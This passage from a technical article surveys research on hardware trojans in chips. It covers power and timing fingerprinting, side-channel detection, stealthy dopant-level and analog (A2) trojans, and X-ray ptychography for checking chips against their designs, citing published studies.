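3. Run the same inputs on every other chip, and set aside any chip that differs from the fingerprint by more than the clean chips differ from each other.

Researchers call the trusted chips golden chips. Engineers record each one's power use and timing, then destroy it in an inspection to confirm that the recordings came from clean hardware.

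*HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico (UNM), breaks a chip's power into two parts:

P = (½CV² + QV) · f · N + IV

V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and N is how much of the circuit switches in each cycle. C is the capacitance that the switching gates charge, and Q is the charge that passes straight through a gate as it switches. The last term is leakage power, which comes from the small current I that flows even when nothing switches. A trojan that hasn't been triggered adds a little to both switching and leakage power, because its trigger switches as it monitors live signals and its idle payload still leaks current. Slowing the clock reduces switching power but not leakage, which makes a large idle payload easier to notice.

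A single power recording is the sum of four things: the power that the design calls for, process variation, the power used by the trojan if there is one, and measurement noise. Process variation is the small, unavoidable difference between chips made from the same design, which occurs because some transistors come out slightly shorter or leakier than others.

Suppose a chip draws 100 mW during the test. Each reading has a random error of 1 mW, and clean chips differ from one another by 2 mW (both standard deviations). A trojan that takes up 0.01% of the circuit, and is as active as the rest, adds 0.01 mW, which is too little to detect in one reading. Averaging n readings divides the random error by √n, so after a million readings the error is 0.001 mW, a tenth of what the trojan adds.

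The engineer now knows very precisely how much power this chip draws, but not how much it would draw without the trojan. A clean chip could easily draw 98 or 102 mW. More readings don't help because the chip's own variation is the same in every one of them. If T is the trojan's added power, σ<sub>p</sub> the process variation and σ<sub>m</sub> the measurement error, the trojan shifts the result by

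d = T / √(σ<sub>p</sub>² + σ<sub>m</sub>²/n)

standard deviations. However large n gets, d can't exceed T/σ<sub>p</sub>, which here is 0.005. If the engineer sets the threshold so that 1% of clean chips fail, about 1.01% of the trojan chips fail too.

Agrawal and colleagues did better by using the shape of the whole recording. Much of the process variation raises or lowers a chip's power throughout the test. For example, a clean chip might draw 100 mW while encrypting and 50 mW while loading data, and a leakier clean chip might draw 104 and 52. A chip with a trojan that is active only during loading might draw 100 and 51. Its loading power is between those of the clean chips, but the loading power minus half the encrypting power is zero for both clean chips and 1 mW for the trojan chip.

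A real recording has thousands of moments instead of two, and a computer finds the useful combinations with a technique called the Karhunen-Loève expansion. It calculates from the golden chips how the power at each moment varies with the power at every other moment, then finds the patterns that account for most of the variation and discards them. Clean chips barely differ in the combinations that remain, so a trojan may stand out there.

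The table continues the example under the optimistic assumption that this step cuts the variation from 2 mW to 0.04 mW without reducing the trojan's contribution. Both columns assume perfect averaging and a threshold that 1% of clean chips fail.

| Trojan's share of the circuit | Added power | Detected from average power | Detected after removing shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 mW | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
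| 1% | 1 mW | 3.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 mW | 1.1% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 mW | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The statistics lower the smallest detectable size by a factor of fifty, but below that the trojan disappears again.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated encryption circuits. According to UNM, they gave the circuits random variation of up to 2, 5 or 7.5% and added trojans taking up 0.01% to 10% of the chip. They could detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They expected that detecting still smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes in how chips are designed. Jin and Makris objected in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008) that the method works only when the trojan is fairly large and process variation fairly low.

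Chips now have far more transistors. In a Rubin processor, 0.01% of the transistors would be 34 million, more than a whole desktop processor had in the late 1990s. Collins's 1,000 extra transistors would be three in every billion.

Measuring the current in several places makes a trojan easier to detect, because its current is compared only with that of nearby circuitry. The UNM slides describe a test by Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues (2010) on 45 real chips, made by IBM on its 65 nm process. Each chip had 4,000 spots where the team could switch on an extra current to imitate a trojan. They used nine of these spots, with currents from 8 to 62 µA, and measured the current through four separate supply connections. In clean chips, the currents at two connections rise and fall together, so the chips lie close to a line when one current is plotted against the other. An imitation trojan near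 one connection moves its chip off the line. The team detected more of the imitation trojans after correcting for differences in wiring resistance, but the correction relied on calibration circuits built into the chips, so someone buying ordinary chips couldn't use it.

An attacker can also design a trojan whose effects are small enough to be hidden by process variation. *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* reports measurements from 40 chips made on an old 0.35 µm process, with two trojans that leak the encryption key through the chip's own radio transmitter. The trojans change the transmission by less than the specification allows for process variation, and production tests miss them.

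### Timing individual paths

Between two ticks of a chip's clock, a signal travels from one register through a series of gates to another register. The time this takes is the path delay, and an extra gate in the path adds to it. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans II* (2018) explains that a trigger that only reads a signal also slows it, because the signal has to charge the trigger's input in addition to its usual load.

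Path delays have an advantage over total power because the rest of the chip doesn't drown out the trojan. Take a path of 20 gates that each need 50 picoseconds (ps). If each gate's delay varies independently by 5%, or 2.5 ps, the whole path varies by 2.5 × √20, or 11 ps. One added gate contributes 50 ps, about 4.5 standard deviations, whether the chip has a thousand gates or a hundred billion. But a trigger input that slows the path by 2 ps shifts it by only 0.2 standard deviations. Larger chips also produce more false positives because they have more paths. Chance alone pushes about 3 clean paths in a million beyond 4.5 standard deviations, so a chip with a billion paths would have more than 3,000 false positives.

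Jin and Makris simulated an encryption circuit about as large as 3,100 simple gates, with random variation of up to 7.5%. They applied 163 test inputs and timed 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced the 163 delays to three numbers, making each chip a point in three-dimensional space. They then found the smallest convex shape that contained the points of 990 clean chips. A chip passed if its point was in or near the shape for all 64 outputs.

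Three of their four trojans put an extra gate in a signal's path. These took up 0.13% of the circuit, and the method caught all 600 chips that had one. The fourth was a counter that read a signal without altering it. The method caught 36% of the 200 chips with the counter, although it was nearly six times as large as the other trojans. A key-leaking trojan could well work this way, since it only has to read the key. Jin and Makris give no false positive rate, which matters because a clean chip has 64 chances to fall outside a shape.

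Delays are also much harder to measure than to simulate. According to UNM, Li and Lach (2008) proposed measuring them with a second register at the end of each path, which runs on a slightly earlier clock. An engineer moves this clock earlier in small steps until the two registers hold different values, which means the second one captured its value before the signal arrived. Ismari, Lamech and colleagues (2016) instead put a timer with a resolution of about 25 ps on the chip. They averaged each path's delay over many chips to cancel the random variation, then compared the average with a simulation of the design. This works well if every chip has the trojan. If only one chip in a hundred has it, its effect on the average is a hundredth as large. Both techniques need extra circuits in the chip, so the designer has to plan for them.

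### Listening for idle circuits

Changing currents in a chip produce magnetic fields that a small coil can pick up. Unlike a power meter, the coil mainly picks up activity close to it. A coil 1.5 mm wide covers about 1.8 mm², or 1/450 of a large die, so there is far less background activity to hide a trojan. On a Rubin die, about 370 million transistors would still be under the coil. The signal also depends on exactly where the coil sits, which adds variation between measurements.

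A mostly idle trojan is hard to detect with power or magnetic measurements because it draws so little current. Nguyen, Cheng and their co-authors instead sent a radio wave at the chip and recorded the reflection (*Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, 2019). A logic gate connects its output to the supply when it produces a 1 and to ground when it produces a 0. The two connections have different impedances, so the reflection changes slightly as gates switch, in a pattern timed to the clock. A trojan's extra gates and wires change this pattern even if its payload never activates.

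The team used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic can be configured after manufacture. They loaded an encryption circuit and, without changing its layout, added a trojan about 1.7% as large. When triggered by one particular 128-bit input, the trojan switches a lot of circuitry on and off to drain the battery. After training on one device and testing on nine others, the team detected the dormant trojan in 100% of the measurements taken with it present, and got the same result for several other trojans.

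This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the ten devices had real process variation. According to *New side-channel and techniques for hardware trojan detection*, a Georgia Tech thesis on the same method, most earlier work ignored such variation, used very few test circuits or assumed that a golden chip was available. Still, FPGAs make the comparison easy because a researcher can load a clean design and then an altered one into the same silicon. A trojan that makes up 1.7% of a small circuit is also proportionally much larger than one of 1,000 transistors in a modern processor.

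Another way to look for idle circuits is to measure the impedance of the power network, the wiring that delivers current to the chip. A network analyser sends a weak signal into the supply connections and measures how much is reflected at each frequency. The reflected fraction follows the same formula as in reflectometry. At low frequencies the result depends mostly on the board's voltage regulator and large capacitors, and at higher frequencies on the package and the die. A trojan's transistors sit between supply and ground, so they add capacitance even when they never switch.

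The added capacitance is tiny, though. If a die has 100 nanofarads between supply and ground and each added transistor contributes a femtofarad, a trojan of 1,000 transistors changes the total by one part in 100,000. Clean dies probably differ from one another by far more, so impedance measurements are better suited to detecting larger changes, such as an extra component on the supply line.

### Two studies from 2026

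*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* proposes power measurement as a quick check for incoming parts, with X-rays or destructive analysis reserved for parts it flags. The researchers tested real silicon, measuring a common microcontroller's power use while it encrypted data. They trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of normal operation and set the threshold so that 1% of normal recordings were flagged. The network then flagged 93.2% of 2,000 recordings made after tampering.

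All of these recordings came from one microcontroller in one session, so the 93.2% is a percentage of recordings, not of devices. The test therefore involved no process variation, which is the main obstacle to power fingerprinting. The researchers also imitated trojans by altering the firmware, the software stored on the chip, rather than the silicon. An extra software routine can keep much of a small processor busy for many clock cycles, while a trojan of a few gates has a much smaller effect.

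Tested on each change separately at the same threshold, the network flagged every recording with a conditional trojan and 99.8% of those with an added delay, but only 52.6% of those in which the firmware flipped one bit of the output. It flagged none of the recordings with a hidden backdoor command, because the test never used that command.

The backdoor recordings apparently differed from the clean ones in some consistent way, although the researchers call the result chance-level. If the two sets were indistinguishable, a backdoor recording would have looked more abnormal than a clean one about half the time. The reported figure is zero, which would mean every backdoor recording looked more normal than every clean one. The cause could be drift between batches of recordings or a side effect of recompiling the firmware, and either could also have inflated the other detection rates. The conditional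 trojan raises a similar doubt. It runs only when the first byte of the input has one particular value, which would happen in about one of every 256 recordings if the inputs were random, yet the network flagged every recording.

Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, try to detect trojans without a clean chip for comparison. They recorded the magnetic signal of an encryption circuit 500 times with a trojan and 500 times without. The trojan leaks the key continuously, spreading each bit over many clock cycles so the leak looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the spreading code. They don't say whether the circuit was in custom silicon or an FPGA.

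Tahghigh and Salmani split each recording into short windows and calculate which frequencies are present in each. A program then sorts the results into clusters, choosing the number that fits best without needless complexity. They repeat this with windows of different lengths. In the clean circuit, short windows gave many clusters and longer ones gave fewer, which they attribute to the windows picking up different phases of the encryption. With the trojan, the number stayed low and settled at about three for medium-length windows. They argue that a constant leak masks the natural variety, so a steady count is a warning sign. They tested only one circuit and one trojan, and they report no detection rate and set no threshold. A trojan that stays dormant wouldn't produce the constant signal the method looks for.

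### The golden-chip problem

Agrawal and colleagues' procedure is a good way to get a golden chip for comparison when the customer designed the chip and distrusts only the foundry. Even if the foundry altered only some of the chips, taking the reference chips apart shows the engineers whether those are clean.

But taking a chip apart reliably shows whether it has a trojan only if the engineers have trustworthy design files and don't overlook the change. Puschner's team at first missed three of ten changes in its 28 nm chip, and some trojans don't alter any visible shape. If the trojan came in a circuit block the designer bought, every chip has it and, as UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans I* (2018) points out, there is no golden model, or trusted reference, to compare against.

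Jin and Makris used 990 clean chips to draw their boundaries, which might be affordable for microcontrollers but not for data-centre processors. A fingerprint can also go out of date. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection*, a change of firmware, clock settings or supply voltage can require measuring authenticated chips again. The study's abstract describes detection "without trusted hardware", but the procedure starts by collecting recordings from devices already known to be clean.

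Several methods replace the golden chip with something else:

| Replacement for the golden chip | What has to be true | Trojans it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation of the chip's emissions | The design is clean and the simulation is accurate | Any already in the design |
| An average over many chips, compared with a simulation | The design is clean and most of the chips share the trojan | Any in the design or in only a few chips |
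| Groups of chips with similar signals | Some of the chips are clean | Any that every chip has |
| Statistics of a single chip's signal | Clean circuits behave differently from infected ones | Dormant ones |

Tahghigh and Salmani attribute the first approach to He, Zhao and colleagues (2017), who predicted a chip's magnetic spectrum from trusted design code. This is useful because a simulation is easier to get than trusted chips. But the customer still has to trust the design, and any error in the simulation looks like a difference in the chip.

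Grouping comes closest to solving the problem. In *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique*, Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) sort chips by their reflected radio signals without deciding in advance which ones are clean. If the foundry altered a third of the chips, and the alteration has a larger effect than process variation, the chips fall into two groups. An inspector can then take apart one chip from each group. If every chip has the trojan, there is only one group, but taking one chip apart can still reveal it. The inspector destroys far fewer chips this way, but still needs a reliable design to compare the opened ones with.

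Tahghigh and Salmani's method doesn't require the design or a second chip, but it does require a baseline for normal behavior. They know that three clusters is suspicious because they also measured the clean version of the same circuit. A clean chip with steady activity, such as a block that runs constantly, might also give a low and stable count. Ruling this out would require measuring many clean circuits and establishing that they were clean.

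Buyers of AI processors usually have neither the design files nor a chip they know to be clean. They can compare the processors with each other, which may expose one that differs from the rest, but this won't reveal a change the factory made to all of them.

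## Trojans designed to leave no visible trace, from 2013

Power fingerprinting depends on taking a few reference chips apart to confirm that they are clean. That only works if a trojan would show up in images of the chip, and until 2013 most researchers assumed it would. Extra transistors and wires are fairly easy to find once an engineer has stripped a chip layer by layer and photographed each layer with an SEM. Several teams then built trojans to find out what this inspection and the electrical tests would miss.

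### Changing the doping and nothing else

Pure silicon conducts poorly, so foundries dope it with traces of other elements. Some of these elements supply mobile electrons, making n-type silicon, while others leave gaps where electrons are missing, making p-type. Each part of a transistor needs the right type. If some parts have the wrong type, the transistor can be stuck on or off, and the gate that contains it may output a 1 whatever its inputs are.

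*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), which extends a 2013 conference paper, describes trojans made by changing the doping of transistors already in the design. The wires, vias and outlines stay the same. Even a heavily doped region has only about one added atom for every 242 silicon atoms, so both types of doping look the same in an ordinary image. Shiyanovskii and colleagues had earlier proposed changing the doping to make chips wear out sooner, but an attacker couldn't predict when a chip would fail. Becker's team wanted to break a chip's security while it kept working.

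The first target was a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers make encryption keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. A clean generator produces 128-bit numbers with 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. The trojan fixes most of the generator's internal bits at values the attacker knows. In the tested version, only 32 bits still varied, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible outputs, few enough for an ordinary computer to try in minutes.

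This generator passed NIST's full set of statistical tests for random numbers because its last step is encryption, which makes the output look random even if very few of the input bits change. It also passed the self-test that the chip runs at power-up, which feeds in known bits and compares a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. A wrong result is very unlikely to match by chance, but the attacker chooses the values of the bits that the trojan holds constant and can use a simulation to look for values that produce a match. Intel had left scan chains out of the generator to keep attackers from using them, so the self-test was the only functional test available.

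The other target was an S-box, the part of an AES encryption circuit that replaces each byte with a different one. The circuit used a style of logic meant to keep its power use from revealing the data. Becker and colleagues changed the doping in one gate so that it still gave the right output but drew extra current for certain data. An attacker who knows which data cause the extra current can recover the key from power measurements.

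Functional tests can't catch this trojan because the outputs are correct. It would also be hard to catch with timing tests, because the altered gate switched within 13 ps of the clean version. The team tried three common power attacks that don't require knowing about the trojan. The trojan made none of them more effective, though one could already identify the key in the clean circuit. These S-box results all come from simulations without measurement noise.

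A foundry could probably make such changes, because companies already sell a very similar doping technique to protect designs from copying. Becker and colleagues concluded that engineers can't reliably certify a chip as golden by taking it apart. Without a reliably certified chip, power and timing comparisons have no trustworthy reference.

### Making the doping visible

Becker's team acknowledged that a dedicated setup might eventually identify the doping, but thought this impractical for millions of small transistors. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) reported in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an ordinary SEM could identify it. Their team, from Mitsubishi Electric and Ritsumeikan University, had a suitable chip because some of its members had been using doping to hide designs from copyists. It was made in Rohm's 180 nm process and held 100 cells in ten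 configurations that differed only in doping.

They polished the chip down to its contacts, the small metal plugs between the transistors and the lowest wires. The configurations were hardly distinguishable under an optical microscope, but in the SEM some contacts appeared bright and others dark.

The explanation is an effect called passive voltage contrast, which engineers already used to find faults in chips. An SEM fires electrons at a surface and counts those that come out. At a suitable beam energy, more electrons leave than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged and pulls some of the escaping electrons back. The detector counts fewer of them, and that spot looks darker. A contact connected to a large conducting region can stay bright by drawing replacement electrons from it. But current crosses a junction between n-type and p-type silicon easily in only one direction, so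 a junction can cut the contact off from its supply. A contact's brightness therefore depends on the doping underneath.

Each doped region is either n-type or p-type, and so is the well, the larger area of silicon around it. That makes four combinations, two of which occur in normal transistors. At 1,500 times magnification, only one combination stood out from the rest, so only some alterations would be visible. Telling all four apart required four times the magnification, and therefore up to 16 times as many images to cover the same area.

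Sugawara and colleagues estimate that an encryption circuit of 15,000 gates on the 180 nm process takes 77 images at the lower magnification. At the higher one, it would take about 1,200 images, or 21 hours at one image a minute. That is manageable for a circuit as important as a random-number generator. An 800 mm² die on the same process would need 2.6 million images, which would take almost five years at that speed. Modern transistors are far smaller and would need even higher magnification. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues still expected good images of the doping across a whole die to be costly and difficult to get.

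An engineer can check the doping of a few critical circuits on a reference chip, but only by destroying the chip. The finding was also a problem for companies that rely on doping to protect their designs from copying. Sugawara's team left open whether designers can stop copyists without also helping people who insert trojans.

### A2, a trigger that stores charge

According to *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), doping trojans can only change existing gates, which makes it hard to build a sophisticated trigger. The payload is therefore usually active from the start, and functional tests may detect it. There are exceptions, such as a doping trojan that activates when the supply voltage dips, but the attacker needs access to the power supply to use it. Trojans with digital triggers stay dormant during tests, but a trigger that counts events can take up many gates.

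A2 replaces the digital counter with a capacitor. Each time a certain wire in the processor switches, a little charge moves onto the capacitor and then gradually leaks away. Normal software rarely switches this wire, so the charge never builds up. The attacker's program switches it over and over until the voltage is high enough to trigger the payload, which changes the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor.

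The team built A2 into an open-source processor called the OR1200 and had it made on a 65 nm process. They needed a real chip because digital simulators don't model the charge on a capacitor, and an analog simulation of the trigger sequence in a whole processor is impractical. The chip covers 2.1 mm². The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 µm, about the size of one or two standard cells. Yang and colleagues put it at less than 0.08% of the chip's area, but their dimensions give about 0.0006%. A digital version needed 91 cells and 30 times the area. The team tested ten chips at six temperatures between −25 °C and 100 °C, and the attack worked every time.

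Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same six temperatures, never triggered the trojan. A manufacturer might run many more tests, and one could happen to switch the wire fast enough to trigger it. But the tester would also have to notice the effect, and most programs run the same way whether or not they have extra privileges.

The trigger adds almost no power for fingerprinting to detect. The processor drew 17 to 24 mW while running the benchmarks. In simulation, the trigger drew at most 0.5 µW, and a second version drew about 0.005 µW. If power varied among clean chips with a standard deviation of 1%, or about 0.2 mW, the higher-power version would shift a chip's power by only 0.0025 standard deviations. The trigger also slowed the wire it was connected to by about 1 ps, in a processor with a clock period of 4,000 ps. Even the on-chip timer of Ismari and colleagues couldn't resolve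 a delay that small.

Yang and colleagues argue that even an SEM would be little help in finding A2, because its trigger looks much like the 100,000 or so other gates. This is true for someone searching by eye without knowing what should be there. An engineer with the layout file has a much easier job, since the trigger sits where the file shows only filler, and new wires run to it. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that A2 is easier to see in the metal layers than a doping trojan. A2 is much harder to detect with electrical tests than by carefully comparing the chip with its design, but an engineer normally has to destroy the chip to make that comparison.

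They thought the best defence was to monitor the chip while it runs. In *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues took up the idea and built a detector into a 130 nm chip alongside a trojan like A2. Such a detector can't help with chips that already exist. Becker and colleagues had pointed out that a foundry willing to alter a chip could alter its detection circuits too.

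A2 belongs to a larger group that Guo, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Capacitors Attack*, call charge-domain trojans. They object that detection methods had generally assumed trojans to be digital. *SenTrojan* describes trojans in the analog parts of sensors. An external physical signal triggers them, so the attacker needs no access to the software, and checks on digital logic don't cover the analog circuitry.

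### Trying to leave no room at 7 nm

A2 and ordinary added logic both need empty space in the layout. Standard cells typically fill only 60 to 70% of a layout, because the wires need room, and even the A2 test chip, at 80% full, had space left. Some researchers had claimed that nobody could insert a trojan once a layout was full enough.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest that ended in March 2023, in which 23 designers in four teams tried to harden six layouts against three attackers. The layouts were for encryption and hashing circuits of roughly 10,000 to 264,000 cells, in a freely available academic model of a 7 nm process. The designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours on the project and the attackers 1,080.

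The designers shrank the layouts, rearranged cells and added working components in the gaps. They weren't allowed to use filler cells, because an attacker can delete those without affecting the circuit. Their layouts also had to meet every timing and manufacturing rule.

The teams closed most of the larger gaps. One layout went from 53% full to as much as 88%, and the best version of another reached 95%. In the first layout, the winning team removed every gap of 20 or more adjoining free sites. But no team used up all the free sites or all the free wiring tracks in any of the six circuits. When a layout is close to 100% full, it is very hard to connect the cells without breaking a manufacturing rule.

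The attackers had 36 trojans, each adding less than 0.5% to the number of cells. They used the industry's standard software for late design changes, which can rearrange existing cells to make room. On its most aggressive setting, the software inserted every trojan into every layout, but the result usually violated timing or manufacturing rules. Against the top three teams, only one of 108 attempts had no violations.

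After the contest, the attackers improved their methods, and 18 of the 108 attempts had no violations. Knechtel and colleagues estimate that with some manual repairs, 84% could have had none, compared with 45% using the methods from the contest. The software took tens of minutes per attempt, so a foundry employee wouldn't need to delay production for long.

The contest organisers made the attackers' task easier by telling them which registers held sensitive data, which a real attacker might have to work out from the layout. Nobody manufactured the chips, and the attackers didn't design the trojans to escape tests on a finished chip. Still, a customer can't treat a crowded layout as evidence that a chip has no trojan. Crowding may be more useful for making a trojan visible, because an attacker who has to move existing cells creates more differences between the chip and its layout file for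 an inspector to notice.

### What each kind of trojan leaves behind

An inspector looking for all of these trojans needs to look for different physical traces:

- Added logic leaves extra transistors, vias and wires, often where the layout file shows empty space or filler. Process variation can hide its effects on power and timing.
- Swapped cells leave the number and outline of the cells unchanged. The trace is a different pattern inside one cell, and for some pairs of cells Dorschel and colleagues found no visible difference in SEM images taken from the back.
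- Altered doping leaves every shape and wire as designed. The trace is a change in how the transistors conduct, which an SEM can show as brighter or darker contacts after someone has polished the chip down to them.
- Analog additions such as A2 leave an extra structure about the size of a standard cell or two, plus the wires that connect it. Their effects on power and timing are far smaller than the normal differences between chips, so an inspector's best chance is an image sharp enough to show single cells and a layout file to compare it with.

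## Imaging a chip's wiring in three dimensions with X-rays, from 2017

Until 2017, engineers who wanted images sharp enough to show a trojan like A2 had to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. X-rays can pass through the whole stack of wiring, but no lens focuses them finely enough, and ordinary CT machines cannot show details smaller than a few hundred nanometres.

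In March 2017, a team led by the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a Swiss national laboratory, published three-dimensional images of a processor's wiring with a resolution of 14.6 nm (*High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*). The team used ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs the chip's structure from the way X-rays scatter as they pass through it, without a lens to form the image.

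### From scattered X-rays to an image

PSI runs the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron in which magnets bend the path of electrons travelling at nearly the speed of light. The electrons give off intense X-rays as they turn. Part of this light is coherent, which means the waves are in step across the width of the beam and can interfere predictably.

Copper and silicon shift the crests of a passing X-ray wave by different amounts. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching*, calculate that for 10 keV X-rays, 50 nm of copper and 50 nm of silicon differ by 0.029 radians, or about 1/200 of a wave. This shift in phase is easier to detect than the tiny amount of X-rays that such thin copper absorbs. But a detector only counts photons, so it can't measure phase directly. Ptychography recovers the phase as follows:

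1. The operator aims a coherent beam at a small spot on the chip, about 2 µm wide in the first PSI experiment.
2. Waves from different parts of the spot interfere, and a detector several metres behind the chip records the resulting diffraction pattern.
3. A motor moves the chip by less than the width of the spot, and the detector records another pattern. Each piece of the chip therefore contributes to several patterns.
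4. A computer looks for the one image of the chip that would produce all of these patterns.
5. The operator turns the chip slightly and repeats the whole scan, usually hundreds of times. The computer combines the images into a three-dimensional one, much as in a CT scan.

The fourth step starts with a guess. If O(r) is the chip's effect on the wave at point r, and P(r) is the beam, the wave leaving the chip at spot number j is

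ψ<sub>j</sub>(r) = P(r − r<sub>j</sub>) · O(r)

and the detector should record I<sub>j</sub> = |F[ψ<sub>j</sub>]|², where F is the Fourier transform. The computer calculates F[ψ<sub>j</sub>] from its current guess. It keeps the calculated phases, replaces the calculated amplitudes with the measured ones, √I<sub>j</sub>, and transforms the result back. This gives a better estimate of the chip at that spot, and the computer moves on to the next. A single pattern could come from many different objects. Neighbouring spots overlap, though, and the estimates have to agree where they do, which normally leaves only one solution. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes running 1,000 rounds of this for each viewing angle.

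The resolution depends on the widest angle at which the detector still collects enough photons, not on the width of the spot, because finer structures scatter X-rays at wider angles. For a feature of width d and a wavelength λ, that angle θ satisfies sin θ = λ/2d. According to Levi and Aeppli's *The Naked Chip* (2022), the first experiment used a wavelength of 0.21 nm, aimed for 13 nm and put the detector about 7 m from the sample. The angle is then just under half a degree, and the most useful photons land about 6 cm from the centre of the pattern. The motor's position also has to be known more precisely than the target resolution, so laser interferometers track the sample continuously.

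### The experiments of 2017, 2019 and 2024

For the first experiment, the team bought an Intel Pentium G3260 in a shop for about $50. They removed its packaging and used a focused ion beam, which mills away material, to cut out a pillar 10 µm wide. They then rotated the pillar in the X-ray beam to image it from many angles, as in a CT scan. *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (Robinson, 2017) reports that the narrowest lines in the images were about 45 nm wide. The team also imaged a pillar from an older chip that PSI had designed. According to the trade journal Electronic Device Failure Analysis, the contacts to that chip's transistor gates varied in thickness and some did not seem fully connected.

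Cutting out a pillar destroys the chip and forces the engineer to choose in advance which part to examine. The second experiment therefore used laminography, the tilted arrangement that also suits circuit boards. The team mounted a whole 16 nm die, 2.5 mm on a side, with its rotation axis at 61° to the beam. They first scanned a square 300 µm wide at a resolution of 500 nm, then a circle 40 µm wide at 18.9 nm. As usual with laminography, the vertical resolution was worse, which Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*.

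The team had marked the area of interest with a small cross of platinum-based material. The cross did not show in the two-dimensional views but appeared once the team combined them in three dimensions, which is encouraging for anyone looking for small additions to a chip. In *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging*, Mirko Holler and Manuel Guizar-Sicairos recall being disappointed at first not to see the cross, though they trusted the views and suspected that it had too little contrast.

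For several years after 2017, the team could not improve on its best resolution by more than a nanometre or two. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, they discovered that the beam was wobbling when they shortened the exposures and the diffraction patterns became sharper. Long exposures had blurred the patterns. Each short exposure contained too few photons, so the team recorded many at each position, sorted them by where the beam had been, and added up those that matched. They called this burst ptychography.

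A second problem was depth of field. Deng and colleagues give the depth that stays in focus as about 5d²/λ, where d is the resolution and λ is the wavelength. At a resolution of 4 nm and a wavelength of 0.2 nm, that is only 0.4 µm. The team's reconstruction method accounts for how the wave spreads inside the sample and can handle samples up to ten times thicker. With both improvements, the team reached a resolution of 4 nm in 2024 and could see individual transistors. The sample came from an AMD Ryzen processor that TSMC had made on its 7 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*.

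| | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Intel Pentium, 22 nm | Logic chip, 16 nm | AMD Ryzen, 7 nm |
| Preparation | Pillar cut out with an ion beam | Bare die, silicon polished down to 20 µm | Piece cut out with an ion beam |
| Width of the region | 10 µm | 40 µm (300 µm for the overview) | under 5 µm |
| Resolution | 14.6 nm | 18.9 nm (500 nm for the overview) | 4 nm |
| Scan time | about a day | 60 hours (30 hours for the overview) | 40 hours |

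The 2017 time is an estimate based on a later scan of a similar pillar, for which the group recorded 914 views at 90 seconds each. The 2024 time comes from Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

### Levi and Aeppli's case for certifying chips

Anthony Levi, who works on semiconductors at the University of Southern California, and Gabriel Aeppli, a physicist at PSI, were part of the team from the start. In a 2022 article, they argue that X-ray scans could establish whether a factory built what the designer intended. According to the article's bold headline, "No trade secret or hardware trojan can hide" from the technique. They say it can already map all the wiring of the most advanced processors in "more than a day" without destroying them, and they expect the time to fall to hours within a few years.

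An image alone doesn't certify a chip, so Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues also worked on extracting the wiring from the image. *Chip Scan* describes how they did this for M1, one of the lowest metal layers of the 16 nm chip. They took a horizontal slice through the three-dimensional image and used software to classify each point as metal or not. Real wires have rough edges that never match the design exactly, so they checked the topology, meaning which pieces of metal connect to which. It matched the GDSII layout file in the portion they checked.

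To test whether software could find a change, Holler and colleagues replaced a small part of M1 in the layout file with a fake pattern. The software found the mismatch, and it could also detect missing wiring. The researchers call this a first step toward certifying that a chip matches its design, and propose a "certified trust service" for customers.

This is good evidence that the images contain the right information, but much weaker evidence that the method would find a trojan. The team changed the layout file instead of the chip, and chose a patch of wiring in a single layer. They don't report how small a change the software can find or how often it flags wiring that is fine. The SEM comparison by Puschner and colleagues showed that false positives can far outnumber real changes even when the images are good.

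Levi became more confident after the 2024 result. He says in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that with a few upgrades there is "no real barrier" to offering chip imaging and reverse engineering as a service. The PSI researchers who ran the experiment are more cautious. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues write that such methods lack the throughput to inspect chips on a large scale.

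### How much of each chip survived

None of the three experiments left a chip complete and unaltered. In 2017 and 2024 the team imaged a fragment too small to work as a circuit. According to the electronics journal's article, the measurement was non-destructive, but preparing the sample was destructive.

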